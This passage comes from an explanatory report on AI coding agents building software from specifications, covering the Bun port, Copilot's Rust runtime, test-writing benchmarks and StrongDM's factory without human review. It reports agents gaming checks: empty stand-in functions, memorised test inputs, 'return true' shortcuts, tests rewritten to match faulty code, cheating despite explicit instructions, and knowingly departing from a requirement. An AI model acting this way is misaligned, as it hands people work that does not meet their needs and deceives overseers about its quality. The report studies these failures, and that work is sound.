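Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project and the Swift language, reviewed the source code two weeks later. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) calls it a "competent textbook implementation", like something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He was impressed that the agents had kept a large design coherent across many parts. But several choices seemed designed to pass the tests, and he thought a person would have built something more general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this.

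The project supports two opposite conclusions about the claim. Agents turned a short brief and a large body of tests into a working compiler while nobody wrote code for them, which suggests that they can build from a specification. But the result was, in the words of Willison (2026), "a long way from being a production-ready compiler", which suggests that even a nearly ideal specification was not enough. Few kinds of software have decades of public test suites, thousands of real programs to try and a trusted older program to compare with. The model had very likely seen other compilers too, and Lattner says it had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust.

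The right conclusion depends on why each fault occurred. The agents failed to meet the 16-bit stage's limit even though it was exact and testable, so better documents would not have helped. The weakness outside the test suite is partly due to the tests themselves, which covered only a sample of C, and the agents appear to have written for that sample. Correctness tests don't measure how fast the compiled program runs, so they could not catch the slow output.

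Carlini has set the same project for each model in the Claude 4 series. Early models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6's compiler could compile Linux. This progression is a reason not to treat the February compiler as evidence of what a good specification can achieve in general.

Agents have since taken on larger jobs. In November, Willison (2026) described an official emulator of Amazon's cloud services, which lets developers test locally without paying for the real services. A swarm of agents wrote it, making 29,684 commits (recorded sets of changes) in the first three weeks. Willison had also given Claude Code a one-sentence prompt for an extension that adds the query language SPARQL to the SQLite database. After more than 12 hours of work, the agents delivered what appeared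 to be a full implementation. Willison could not feasibly review it and did not know how valuable it was.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is the closest later comparison with the compiler for the first version of the claim. It runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves at the right moment. Mistakes in doing this caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

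Here the old program served as the specification, and the agents could both read its source code and run it. Bun's tests carried over unchanged because its developers had written them in TypeScript rather than Zig. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests that make almost 1.4 million checks.

Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He began with about three hours of discussion on how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, which Claude turned into a porting guide. Agents then examined every field of every data structure and recorded how long its memory had to last, and two more agents reviewed each proposal. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

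For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that new code, which compiled and looked plausible, freed a block of memory while a library was still using it.

At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once and wrote 1,300 lines a minute. When they had translated every file, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as their task list. Once the program ran, they used the failing tests in the same way. Two days after the first complete run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

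Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days, and when it went wrong, changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a folder began to undo one another's work with git commands, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when the goal was to make everything compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

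On 14 May, every test passed on all six platforms. The 11 days in the headlines are the time it took to reach that point. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand and merged the new code into the main version, but was not yet confident enough to release it. The first stable release, Bun 1.4, came more than two months later. In the meantime, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up round-the-clock fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

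### What Bun's tests missed

By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 regressions, faults that the old version did not have. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently.

One involved an assertion, a line of code that checks a programmer's assumption. The Zig assertion runs in every build, but release builds leave out the Rust version that the agents chose, along with any code inside it. One assertion contained a call that added a file to the list Bun's development server uses to refresh pages. Release builds skipped the call, and refreshing broke for some projects. Debug builds, which developers use for testing, worked normally.

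In another case, an agent wrote 64 as a placeholder and left a note to put in the real value later. The real value was 2,048 for the list that held long file names, so the placeholder cut the number Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects reached that limit, and reaching it also triggered a counting mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. A smaller fault added a stray letter to some package names, so "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

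All these faults got past more than a million checks and at least two reviewing agents. *Rust on My Bun*, an essay on the port, quotes a more serious complaint, one of many that users filed after the merge. The user reported that the code failed even basic checks with Miri, a tool that detects invalid memory use in Rust programs, and that code marked as safe could cause undefined behaviour. If so, the port had not yet delivered the guarantee of memory safety that was the main reason for choosing Rust. The old tests could not have revealed this, because the old program had no such guarantee to test. Sumner later reported that Miri runs on a growing part of the code, and that about 4 percent of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot enforce its usual memory rules.

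Despite these faults, the new version is clearly better in some ways. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the Rust version used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the Zig version. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison inspected an installed copy of Claude Code in July and found that it contained the new Bun. The Rust version is therefore in production use in the ordinary sense, on what Willison estimates to be millions of devices.

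### GitHub's gradual replacement

GitHub's Copilot runtime, the harness behind several of the company's coding products, runs agent sessions, tools and calls to models. The team wanted to rewrite it from TypeScript to Rust so that other programs could include it directly, without the separate software that TypeScript needs.

Sumner had Bun's agents translate everything before any of it could run, whereas Toub's team moved GitHub's Copilot runtime to Rust one component at a time. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that each proposed change moved one component and that the team shipped 135 releases during the port, more than one a day. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 such changes and explains that an interface called N-API let the old and new parts work together in the meantime. When a product changes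 one piece at a time, its users test each piece soon after it is finished, and the cause of a new fault is easier to find.

On social media, GitHub credited the port to "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense. Toub drove the work, but teammates reviewed it and built the connections that let programs in other languages use the runtime. Engineer's Codex estimates that Toub himself spent about three weeks on the port, spread over three and a half months. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

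Jovanović states that no human read all 800,000 lines of code. If 128 changes produced them, the average change contained more than 6,000 lines. GitHub therefore relied on a combination of automated tests, reviews and frequent releases.

In the company's own benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program. It was 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another program, an option that users had to turn on. According to GitHub (2026), the Copilot command-line tool was running on the Rust version by late August, although its terminal interface was still in TypeScript.

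### How far an old program can serve as an oracle

In February, a developer of the web browser Ladybird had Claude Code and Codex translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The developer used the old C++ code as an even stricter check, requiring the Rust version to match its output byte for byte at two internal stages of the engine. This could expose a mistake even if the final result looked right. According to the account quoted by Willison (2026), the port took two weeks, produced about 25,000 lines of code and caused no regressions.

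This result is cleaner than Bun's, but not only because of the strict comparison. The code was far smaller and relatively self-contained, and public tests already covered it well. The developer also chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

An old program is less useful for checking a rewrite when people are still changing it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, looked at several attempts to have agents rewrite it in Rust. In a passage on Willison's site, he says agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. The real curl gained more than 200 bug fixes in that time, including a few for security flaws, and none of the copies had them. GitHub avoided this problem by replacing components inside the version its team was still improving, and Bun's port was finished quickly enough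 to limit it.

Many old systems also depend on things outside their own code. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, says that when a codebase is older than its team, some of its rules exist only in people's memories, in other services and in what other teams expect. An agent can run such a program repeatedly without learning that another department relies on one of its odd outputs.

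For code of mixed quality, Osmani recommends writing characterization tests before an agent changes anything. These record what the program does now, whether or not it is correct. For the restaurant till, such a test would split a bill for every party size from one to twenty and save the results, which would reveal the service charge for parties of eight. Osmani wants a person involved in every step of work on payments, permissions and payroll. Engineer's Codex agrees that an existing application makes a good specification for agents, but says they miss its hidden behaviour.

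### A new platform with nothing to copy

A new business system has no older version to compare it with. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex argues that this makes new systems harder for agents, because there isn't always a way to check whether the result is right. People have to decide how the screens should feel and whether a feature is needed, and they can often work this out only by trying things.

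The consultancy Thoughtworks says its agents turned requirements written in ordinary language into a "production-grade" enterprise platform in four weeks (Kartik, 2026, *From specification to production*). If that is accurate, agents can do well at level 1 or 2 with far less to check their work against than Bun's agents had.

But the account comes from the company that built the platform and sells this kind of work, and "production-grade" is the company's own assessment. By contrast, readers can compare Carlini's description of the C compiler with Lattner's review, and they can look at Bun's public code and its users' complaints. The four weeks also cover only the work from requirements to platform. They exclude the time spent deciding what to ask for, which participants at Thoughtworks' June retreat had named as a bottleneck.

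Graham Dumpleton's work on Muru suggests that a developer's experience can supply the missing specification. Muru is a new server for Python web applications that Dumpleton is building with AI. It has no old version to imitate, but Dumpleton wrote a widely used server of the same kind 20 years ago. In a post that Willison quotes, Dumpleton says that the AI may do much of the work, but a person still has to decide what isn't good enough yet. Two decades of mistakes on the earlier server helped Dumpleton make those decisions.

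### Who built the checks

The bills for these projects cover the model's work but not the checks that the agents relied on. Other people had spent years building the test suites for C compilers, and GCC took decades to develop. Bun's developers had been adding tests since early in the project. A company whose software has few tests would have to pay for such checks before it could expect similar results.

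Even with what they inherited, neither Carlini nor Sumner had a complete set of checks when the agents began. Carlini watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He added continuous integration and the comparison with GCC only when the agents ran into trouble, and Sumner added rules for the same reason. Some tests used up all the machine's memory or disk space, so Sumner also had to isolate them from one another, but the machine still crashed several times.

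The agents therefore wrote the code without much help, but they didn't work from a finished, fixed specification. When reviewing the million-line change, Sumner focused on the process. Sumner read many of the Zig and Rust files side by side, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and the writing agents were following the porting guide.

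## Do passing tests show that the software meets its specification?

Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks, and it still missed 19 regressions. A specification usually covers far more inputs than any test suite could try.

The bill splitter is an exception because it has so few possible inputs. Totals of up to $1,000 in whole cents, split among up to 20 people, give two million cases, and a computer could check every one against the formula in seconds. A parser for web pages has no such limit on its input. Just 20 keyboard characters can form about 4 × 10³⁹ different strings, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²³ years.

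If a specification gives a set of acceptable outputs S(x) for every possible input x, a program P meets it when P(x) belongs to S(x) for every x. A test suite checks this only for inputs in a finite set T. If a correct program is changed to give a wrong output for one input outside T, it violates the specification but still passes every test. The same can be done with any untested input, so at least as many wrong programs pass the suite as there are untested inputs. When there are too many inputs to try, only a mathematical proof can rule out all of these programs.

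Passing the tests therefore doesn't prove that software meets its specification. Yang and colleagues say that a program that fails ProgramBench's tests is definitely wrong, but one that passes may still differ from the original on untested inputs.

This argument leaves open how often real programs pass their tests and are still wrong. Such errors were common on HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 short Python problems. When the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 28.9 percent, according to *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), a later benchmark for clinical software.

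In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced programs that pass their tests but violate their specification. They took 30 features from 13 open-source Python projects, split each feature's description into separate requirements, and had a language model break one requirement at a time. They kept only broken versions that still passed the feature's existing tests, which left 291. This shows that good projects' test suites can miss many such mistakes, though not how often an agent would make them by accident.

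### Measuring a test suite

The usual measure of a test suite is its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. ProgramBench's machine-written suites cover 80 percent of lines on average, compared with 57 percent for the suites written by the projects' developers.

But a test can run a line of code without checking that it did the right thing. Some tests check only that the program finished without an error. When Yang and colleagues generated tests without a filter for weak checks, a dummy program passed 18.5 percent of them. The filter cut this to 3.7 percent, and the team then deleted every test that the dummy still passed.

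A more demanding measure is to break the program on purpose and count how often the tests fail. Testers call each broken version a mutant, and say that a test suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Two numbers then describe the suite:

- The validity rate is the share of tests that pass on the correct program.
- The mutation score is the share of mutants that the valid tests detect.

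Suppose an agent writes 200 tests for a program that has 67 mutants, or broken versions. If 192 of the tests pass on the correct program, the validity rate is 96 percent. The other eight are wrong and are excluded from the mutation score, because a test that fails on every program would "detect" every mutant. If the 192 valid tests detect 37 of the 67 mutants, the mutation score is 55 percent, and the other 30 mutants pass every valid test.

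The agent's repaired bill splitter is in effect such a mutant, and splitting $2.00 among three people is a test that detects it.

### What agents' own tests detect

The numbers in this example are close to the best result in the largest study of agent-written test suites. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026), from a team mostly at ETH Zurich, measures how well agents can test a whole program when they have only its specification.

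The researchers started from ProgramBench's 200 programs and its hidden tests, removed unreliable tests, and kept the 165 programs that still had enough tests. The developers' own documentation was too vague to test against, so a coding agent wrote a new specification for each program, describing every behaviour that the reference tests check. Other agents then tried out each draft by writing a program and a test suite from it. The researchers' system classified each failure as the agent's mistake or a defect in the specification, and repaired the defects. This continued until the specification accounted for fewer than 5 percent of the failures among the new tests. The researchers also checked the results by hand. The median specification is about 5,600 words long.

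To make the mutants, the researchers picked six reference tests for each section of a specification. For each test, an agent changed the original program to make that test fail. The researchers kept the three best candidates per section, and agents refined them to break as little else as possible. Exactly one reference test fails for 73 percent of the final mutants. There are 12,130 mutants, an average of 74 per program.

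Each agent had up to six hours to write tests from the specification, with no program to run and no internet access. Separately, the same models wrote the program from the same specification. The table gives averages over the 165 programs.

| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Reference tests its own program passed | Cost of the test suite | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 | 37 min |
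| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 | 12 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 | 9 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 | 8 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 | 19 min |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 | 4 min |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. Programs written by Opus 5 passed about 92 percent of the reference tests, but the tests it wrote detected only 55.5 percent of the mutants (programs with deliberately inserted bugs). The model had interpreted the specifications well, since 96 percent of its tests were also valid.

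This matters because the software still has faults. At a 92 percent pass rate, it fails more than 50 of the 679 tests in a typical reference suite. An agent working alone would have to find those faults with its own tests, which could easily miss half of them.

To check whether the agents had left out tests because they were unsure of the right outputs, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original program to run as well as the specification. Its validity rate rose from 94.4 to 98.4 percent, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. A reference program gives the right output for any input, but the agent still has to choose the inputs, so the advantage of level 4 on the four-level scale is smaller than it looks.

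The suites mostly tested each main feature and left out combinations and unusual cases. One of the programs, ast-grep, searches code for patterns, and its specification requires the search command to accept several files. A mutant ignored the second file. Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and detected the mutant, but Sol's test used only one file and missed it. In another case, a mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus 5's test ran the right command but missed the mutant because it checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

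Sol's suites also missed mutants partly because they had about 80 percent fewer tests than the reference suites. But Opus 5 wrote only 9 percent fewer tests than the reference suites and still missed almost half the mutants, so the choice of tests matters as well as the number. Raising Sol's effort setting from the lowest to a much higher one increased the share of mutants it detected from 31.3 to 46.5 percent, and the cost per program from $0.45 to $2.40.

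These scores depend on specifications that few real projects have. When the researchers replaced their own specifications with the extensive official documentation of 30 programs, Sol's mutation score on those programs fell from 25.5 to 4.0 percent.

A score of 55 percent doesn't mean that 45 percent of real bugs would go undetected, though. The researchers chose mutants that each break only one narrow behaviour, while many real bugs break several things at once. They also built the mutants from the reference tests, so those tests detect every mutant by design. A good human-written suite might score well below 100 percent, but the study doesn't include one for comparison.

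*SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using recorded defects in 78 open-source Python projects. Seven leading agents had to write tests from functional requirements, without a bug report or a list of files to look at. On average, 91 percent of their tests passed on the current code, and the tests covered 80 percent of the code that the benchmark focused on. But the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code only 26 percent of the time, so the first two figures alone would make the software look better tested than it was.

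In a second task, the agents ran code to locate the defects. They identified 78 percent of the faulty files but only 51 percent of the faulty functions. The share of faulty functions they identified was less than 3 percentage points higher when they wrote their own tests than when they used the projects' existing ones.

### Telling agents how to test

Agents that choose poor tests might do better if someone told them to use a better method. The programmer Dan Luu tried this in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026), where agents had to implement Zstd, a widely used compression format, in Rust. Luu explains in an earlier post about the same task that agents get the published standard and its list of corrections, but no internet access and no tests. The hidden tests check behaviour that a programmer can easily derive from the standard, and leave out the rarest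 corner cases.

Luu compared 26 versions of the prompt. One added no instructions about testing. Most of the others told the agent to use a particular technique or tool, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Use Lean 4", and one just added "Make no mistakes". Luu also tried four "skills", files of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. Each condition had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at high effort, all with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The main score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

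Before seeing the results, Luu wrote down six predictions:

- Test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks, would do worse than other approaches (55 percent confidence).
- Formal methods, which use mathematical models or proofs, would not do better (52 percent).
- "Make no mistakes" would not beat having no instructions (95 percent).
- None of three published testing skills would do better (55 to 65 percent each).

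Luu counted all six as correct. No approach was far ahead of the rest, and agents with no testing instructions did well above average. Luu had also privately expected Lean, a proof tool, to do well among the formal methods and a skill of Luu's own to be mediocre. Both guesses were wrong, and Luu's skill got the highest score.

The named techniques didn't help much because the agents hardly used them properly. Most relied on ordinary tests and added a token use of the technique:

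- Agents told to use fuzzing mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected at once. Only 10 of 160 runs generated random inputs with a realistic structure, and about half of those found real bugs.
- Differential testing should compare independent implementations. No agent wrote two full ones, and agents that compared smaller pieces tended to write the same bug twice.
- Verus, a proof tool, can show that Rust code matches a specification. Agents used it to prove simple facts that had little to do with the likely bugs, and some of the proofs just restated their own assumptions.
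- Test-driven development roughly doubled the number of tests. In 67 of 160 runs, agents had failing tests before they did much implementation, compared with none in the runs without instructions. But their programs were worse.

Many of the tests could not have detected the mistakes they were meant to find. Zstd can divide data into four streams, and a program might put them in the wrong order. Agents often tested this with four identical streams, so any order would give the same result. Other agents tested whether the program read bits in the right direction, but used a sequence that reads the same both ways. The bill splitter's $90.00 test has the same weakness, because equal shares can't show whether the function puts the larger amounts first.

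Luu's own skill instructed agents to list the likely mistakes before writing any code, then find inputs for which a correct program and a mistaken one would give different results. Even so, one agent identified the direction of the bits as risky, derived the right answer independently, audited its code, and then tested it with a sequence that reads the same both ways, which could not reveal whether the bits were reversed.

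The experiment covers one model and mainly one task, though 40 runs of each condition on IMAP, an email protocol, gave similar results. Luu also warns against reading much into the exact ranking. Agents given one popular skill scored almost as well as those given no instructions, but partly because the 16 that ignored the skill or read it too late to matter all wrote perfect programs.

Results from the short prompts also show little about what agents can do with more guidance. Luu finds that if a person sets up a sensible test structure, looks at what the agent does and adds a few more sentences, the tests often become good quickly. In a separate post, *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports seeing a workflow with heavy testing and no code review produce better software than any workflow that relied on review. This evidence is Luu's experience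 rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that agents test poorly by default and that an expert can fix much of this. Agents working without a human team would not have such an expert.

### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

Agents can also pass tests by pursuing the score at the expense of what it should measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure how well passing tests show that software meets its specification. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests use the same features together. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test does both in one query. The specification says that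 people will use the features in combination, so a program that meets it should pass both sets.

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The gap never exceeded 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, but for those over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points in the worst case, where the program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, however, and some small programs also did badly.

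Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. A few programs were deliberate exploits, including a "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that is trying to build a working database can also write features that work separately and fail together. The gap is therefore better evidence of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents cheat.

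Luu noticed something similar in another programmer's public comparison of programming languages, where many of the agents' programs passed every visible test but left out large parts of the specification. The agents may have worked out what they could skip, or, as Luu points out, the tests may have been too thin. Some tests were also faulty. Two passed whatever value the program produced. Another looked for the program in the wrong place. One agent adjusted its environment to get around this, and the test then ran that agent's program for every later entrant.

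In one ProgramBench experiment, Yang and colleagues measured deliberate rule-breaking by giving four models internet access and telling them not to cheat. Nine language-model judges read the record of each run, and the researchers counted a run as cheating if most of the judges did. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36 percent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 percent, Gemini 3 Flash on 20 percent and GPT-5 mini on 1 percent. In most of the runs counted as cheating, the model had looked up the original source code.

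These rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks for the three models with the highest rates. They also measure something different from SpecBench's gap, since a program copied from the original may meet the specification perfectly, and a company might want it if the licence allows copying. The rates are still relevant because the agents ignored an explicit instruction when breaking it made the task easier, and a good specification contains many such instructions.

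Agents may also depart from a specification when they have no test to satisfy. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes runs in which an agent considers a design that meets a requirement, then chooses one that doesn't because it seems good enough. In one task, the agent had to let users correct the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already succeeded. The agent first planned to change only the failed fields, but then chose a simpler design that could overwrite the others. It wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished program failed 2 of 69 hidden tests.

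Before agents wrote any code, the researchers asked them where they planned to depart from the task description. The question made the agent an adviser to the people who wrote the description, so that reporting a departure would not mean admitting a mistake. The agent then had to check each reported choice against the description. This raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, from 44 to 50 percent. Asking the agent to look for mistakes in its plan had almost no effect. Some failures to meet a clear specification are therefore choices that the agent can identify when asked in the right way.

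### Hidden tests, separate test authors and stronger models

One answer to this evidence from people who trust tests is to hide some of the tests from the agent. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed faults that the visible ones missed, and the company StrongDM keeps its test scenarios away from the agent that builds the software. But a hidden suite is still finite, and someone has to write it. TestSuiteBench suggests that a suite written by an agent will miss many violations.

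Another option is to have a different agent write the tests. An agent that misreads the specification may put the same mistake into its code and its tests, and the tests will then pass. Luu saw many tests that recorded a wrong result as the expected one. A different agent might read the specification correctly, but SpecGuardBench found a further problem with letting that agent see the code.

In SpecGuardBench, an agent gets one requirement and an existing implementation, and is told to follow the requirement, not the code. It must write checks that reject programs that break the requirement and accept programs that meet it. None of the four agents did both on more than 63 percent of the 291 tasks. Their checks often demanded details that were in the implementation but not in the requirement, so they rejected correct alternatives. When the implementation itself broke the requirement, the agents'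 success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.

These results favour test authors who see only the specification. The agents in TestSuiteBench worked this way, and their tests were weak, though nearly all were valid. Using several authors helped a little. Opus 5's suites detected 54 percent of the mutants, and adding the suites from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59 percent. Human authors also make mistakes, often by requiring details that the specification leaves open. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from a well-known benchmark, which found that at least 59 percent had tests that reject correct solutions.

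Stronger models do better on this problem, which gives some hope that future models will solve it. In TestSuiteBench, the best model detected almost three times as many mutants as the weakest. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, although even the strongest had a gap. Zhao and colleagues also found that letting agents keep working did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

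Feedback may affect the quality of an agent's tests as much as the choice of model does. *DVBench* (2026) tests agents on chip verification, in which engineers write software to check a chip's design before manufacturing. Agents can run simulations, read the reports and revise their work for up to 300 turns. GPT-6 Astra detected an average of 86 percent of the mutants in DVBench, compared with 50 percent in TestSuiteBench. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell how much of the difference is due to feedback, but the same model can evidently write much stronger tests under some conditions than others.

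However, Astra's results varied between chip tasks. Each task has ten mutants, and Astra detected all ten on only 56 percent of the tasks and fewer than seven on average on the rest. Someone who used its tests on a new chip, without known mutants to try them on, would have no easy way to tell whether the suite was strong or weak.

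## Can review by other AI agents replace human review?

Because tests miss faults, many software teams also have a second person read each change before it is added to the main version of a program. This kind of review is one of the claim's conditions, but the reviewer doesn't have to be a person. If only people can review changes well, agents can't produce software on their own.

Agents already do much of the reviewing in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 changes that agents proposed to popular projects, and 61 percent of them had no recorded review. Of the changes with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 59 percent, people alone reviewed 10 percent, and both reviewed 31 percent. A person left a recorded review on about one in six of all the changes. The share that people actually reviewed is probably higher, because maintainers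 can read a change without leaving a comment.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's systems, has gone furthest in removing human review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by its co-founder McCarthy (February 2026), describes a "software factory" that a three-person team started in July 2025. The factory's two rules are that people must not write code or review it.

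*The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarises Dan Shapiro's scale, which puts this way of working at the top. Shapiro modelled the scale on the levels of self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the program, with snippets from a model |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them in full |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the model and reviews every line |
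| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full-time while AI writes most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, as a manager would |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Designs the system that builds and checks the software |

The top level gets its name from factories where robots work with the lights off. StrongDM's version works roughly as follows:

1. People write specifications, constraints and scenarios. A scenario is a story of someone using the product from start to finish.
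2. Agents write the code from the specifications.
3. Other agents play the users in the scenarios and try out the product while it is being built.
4. A language model judges whether each attempt would have satisfied the user.
5. The builders revise the code and the cycle repeats until the results are good enough.

The team added the scenarios because ordinary tests had proved inadequate. McCarthy recalls that agents took shortcuts such as "return true", a line that passes a narrow test without doing any work. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code. The team therefore often keeps scenarios outside the code, where the agents writing it can't see them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective.

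StrongDM also replaced pass and fail with a score it calls satisfaction, the share of all observed attempts at all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. One reason is that much of its software contains language models, so the same request can produce different results. But a single score can hide differences that matter a great deal for security software. Suppose the agents try 40 scenarios 25 times each, and the judge approves 975 of the 1,000 attempts. The resulting satisfaction of 97.5 percent could mean that many scenarios had a few harmless failures, or that one scenario, such as cutting off a dismissed employee's access, failed all 25 times.

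The product manages permissions in other companies' services, which limit how many requests a customer can send. StrongDM's agents therefore built working copies of six of them: Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's full public documentation and had it write an imitation. The copies also had to work with the popular client libraries that programs use to connect to the real service. The team then compared each copy with the live service until it found no more differences, according to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*. The copies let agents run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

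Nobody at StrongDM inspects the code. The company's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a machine-learning model, which engineers can't read and so judge by the model's behavior. But people can read source code, so StrongDM is giving up an available check.

### What outsiders have learned about the factory

McCarthy gives no defect rate and no comparison with code that people reviewed. The best public evidence is cxdb, a tool for storing agents' conversations, which the team released with about 32,000 lines of code. One reader in the Hacker News thread *Building Attractor* spent a few minutes with that code and reported that parts of it ignored errors. Other parts decided what to do by searching for words in the program's own error messages, so rewording a message could change the program's behaviour. Another reader noticed that the instructions pointed to a download that didn't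 exist.

A team member replied that they had decided only days earlier to release cxdb and would have agents work on the problems. The team member also conceded that, in general, human expertise can currently beat the models. The critic had not been sure that any of the problems were actual bugs, and cxdb is a supporting tool, not the access product. But someone reading the code can notice a swallowed error long before any scenario triggers it.

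Readers of the thread also argued about whether code can be judged by its outside behaviour alone. One described an agent whose code searched a whole table to delete a single entry, which passed the tests but was needlessly slow. Another answered that the owner should specify the speed and test for it, without looking at the code. A third objected that nobody can specify how every pair of operations will interact.

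The team also released Attractor, the coding agent that runs the factory, as a specification with no code. A reader gave the specification to Claude, and Claude built a working agent from it. That agent built a better toy weather app than Claude had built by itself. This is modest evidence that the specifications are good, but it doesn't show how reliable the factory's products are.

StrongDM had already agreed to be bought by the security company Delinea when it made the factory public. Delinea (2026) announced the deal on 15 January, and *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) reported its completion on 5 March. By June, two of the factory's three founders, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, had left to start Software Dark Factories Inc, which helps other companies build their own factories. In Commoncog's *Reflections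 on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026), the host of a demonstration they gave that month, who had doubted that the approach could work, compared it to watching "my idea of software engineering die". The host still hadn't fully accepted the approach, and a demonstration can't show how often a product fails in use.

Another attempt ended in a major failure, according to a talk by Dex Horthy that Osmani (2026) recounts in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*. Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran a factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code, and the failure took painstaking manual debugging to track down. Osmani blames "comprehension debt", the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands, which can build up while every test passes. According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, only a few companies have written publicly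 about going as far as StrongDM, so there are too few cases to estimate how often the method works.

### A builder and a critic

Unlike StrongDM's agents, which judge the product from outside, the reviewer in Block's "adversarial cooperation" method can read the code as well as run it. A "player" agent writes the program and a "coach" agent reviews it. Both get a requirements document about a page long. The coach disregards the player's own report, compiles and tries the program, compares it with the requirements and lists what is missing. A new player, with no memory of the earlier turn, then works through the list. The run ends when a coach approves the program or when it reaches the turn limit, typically ten.

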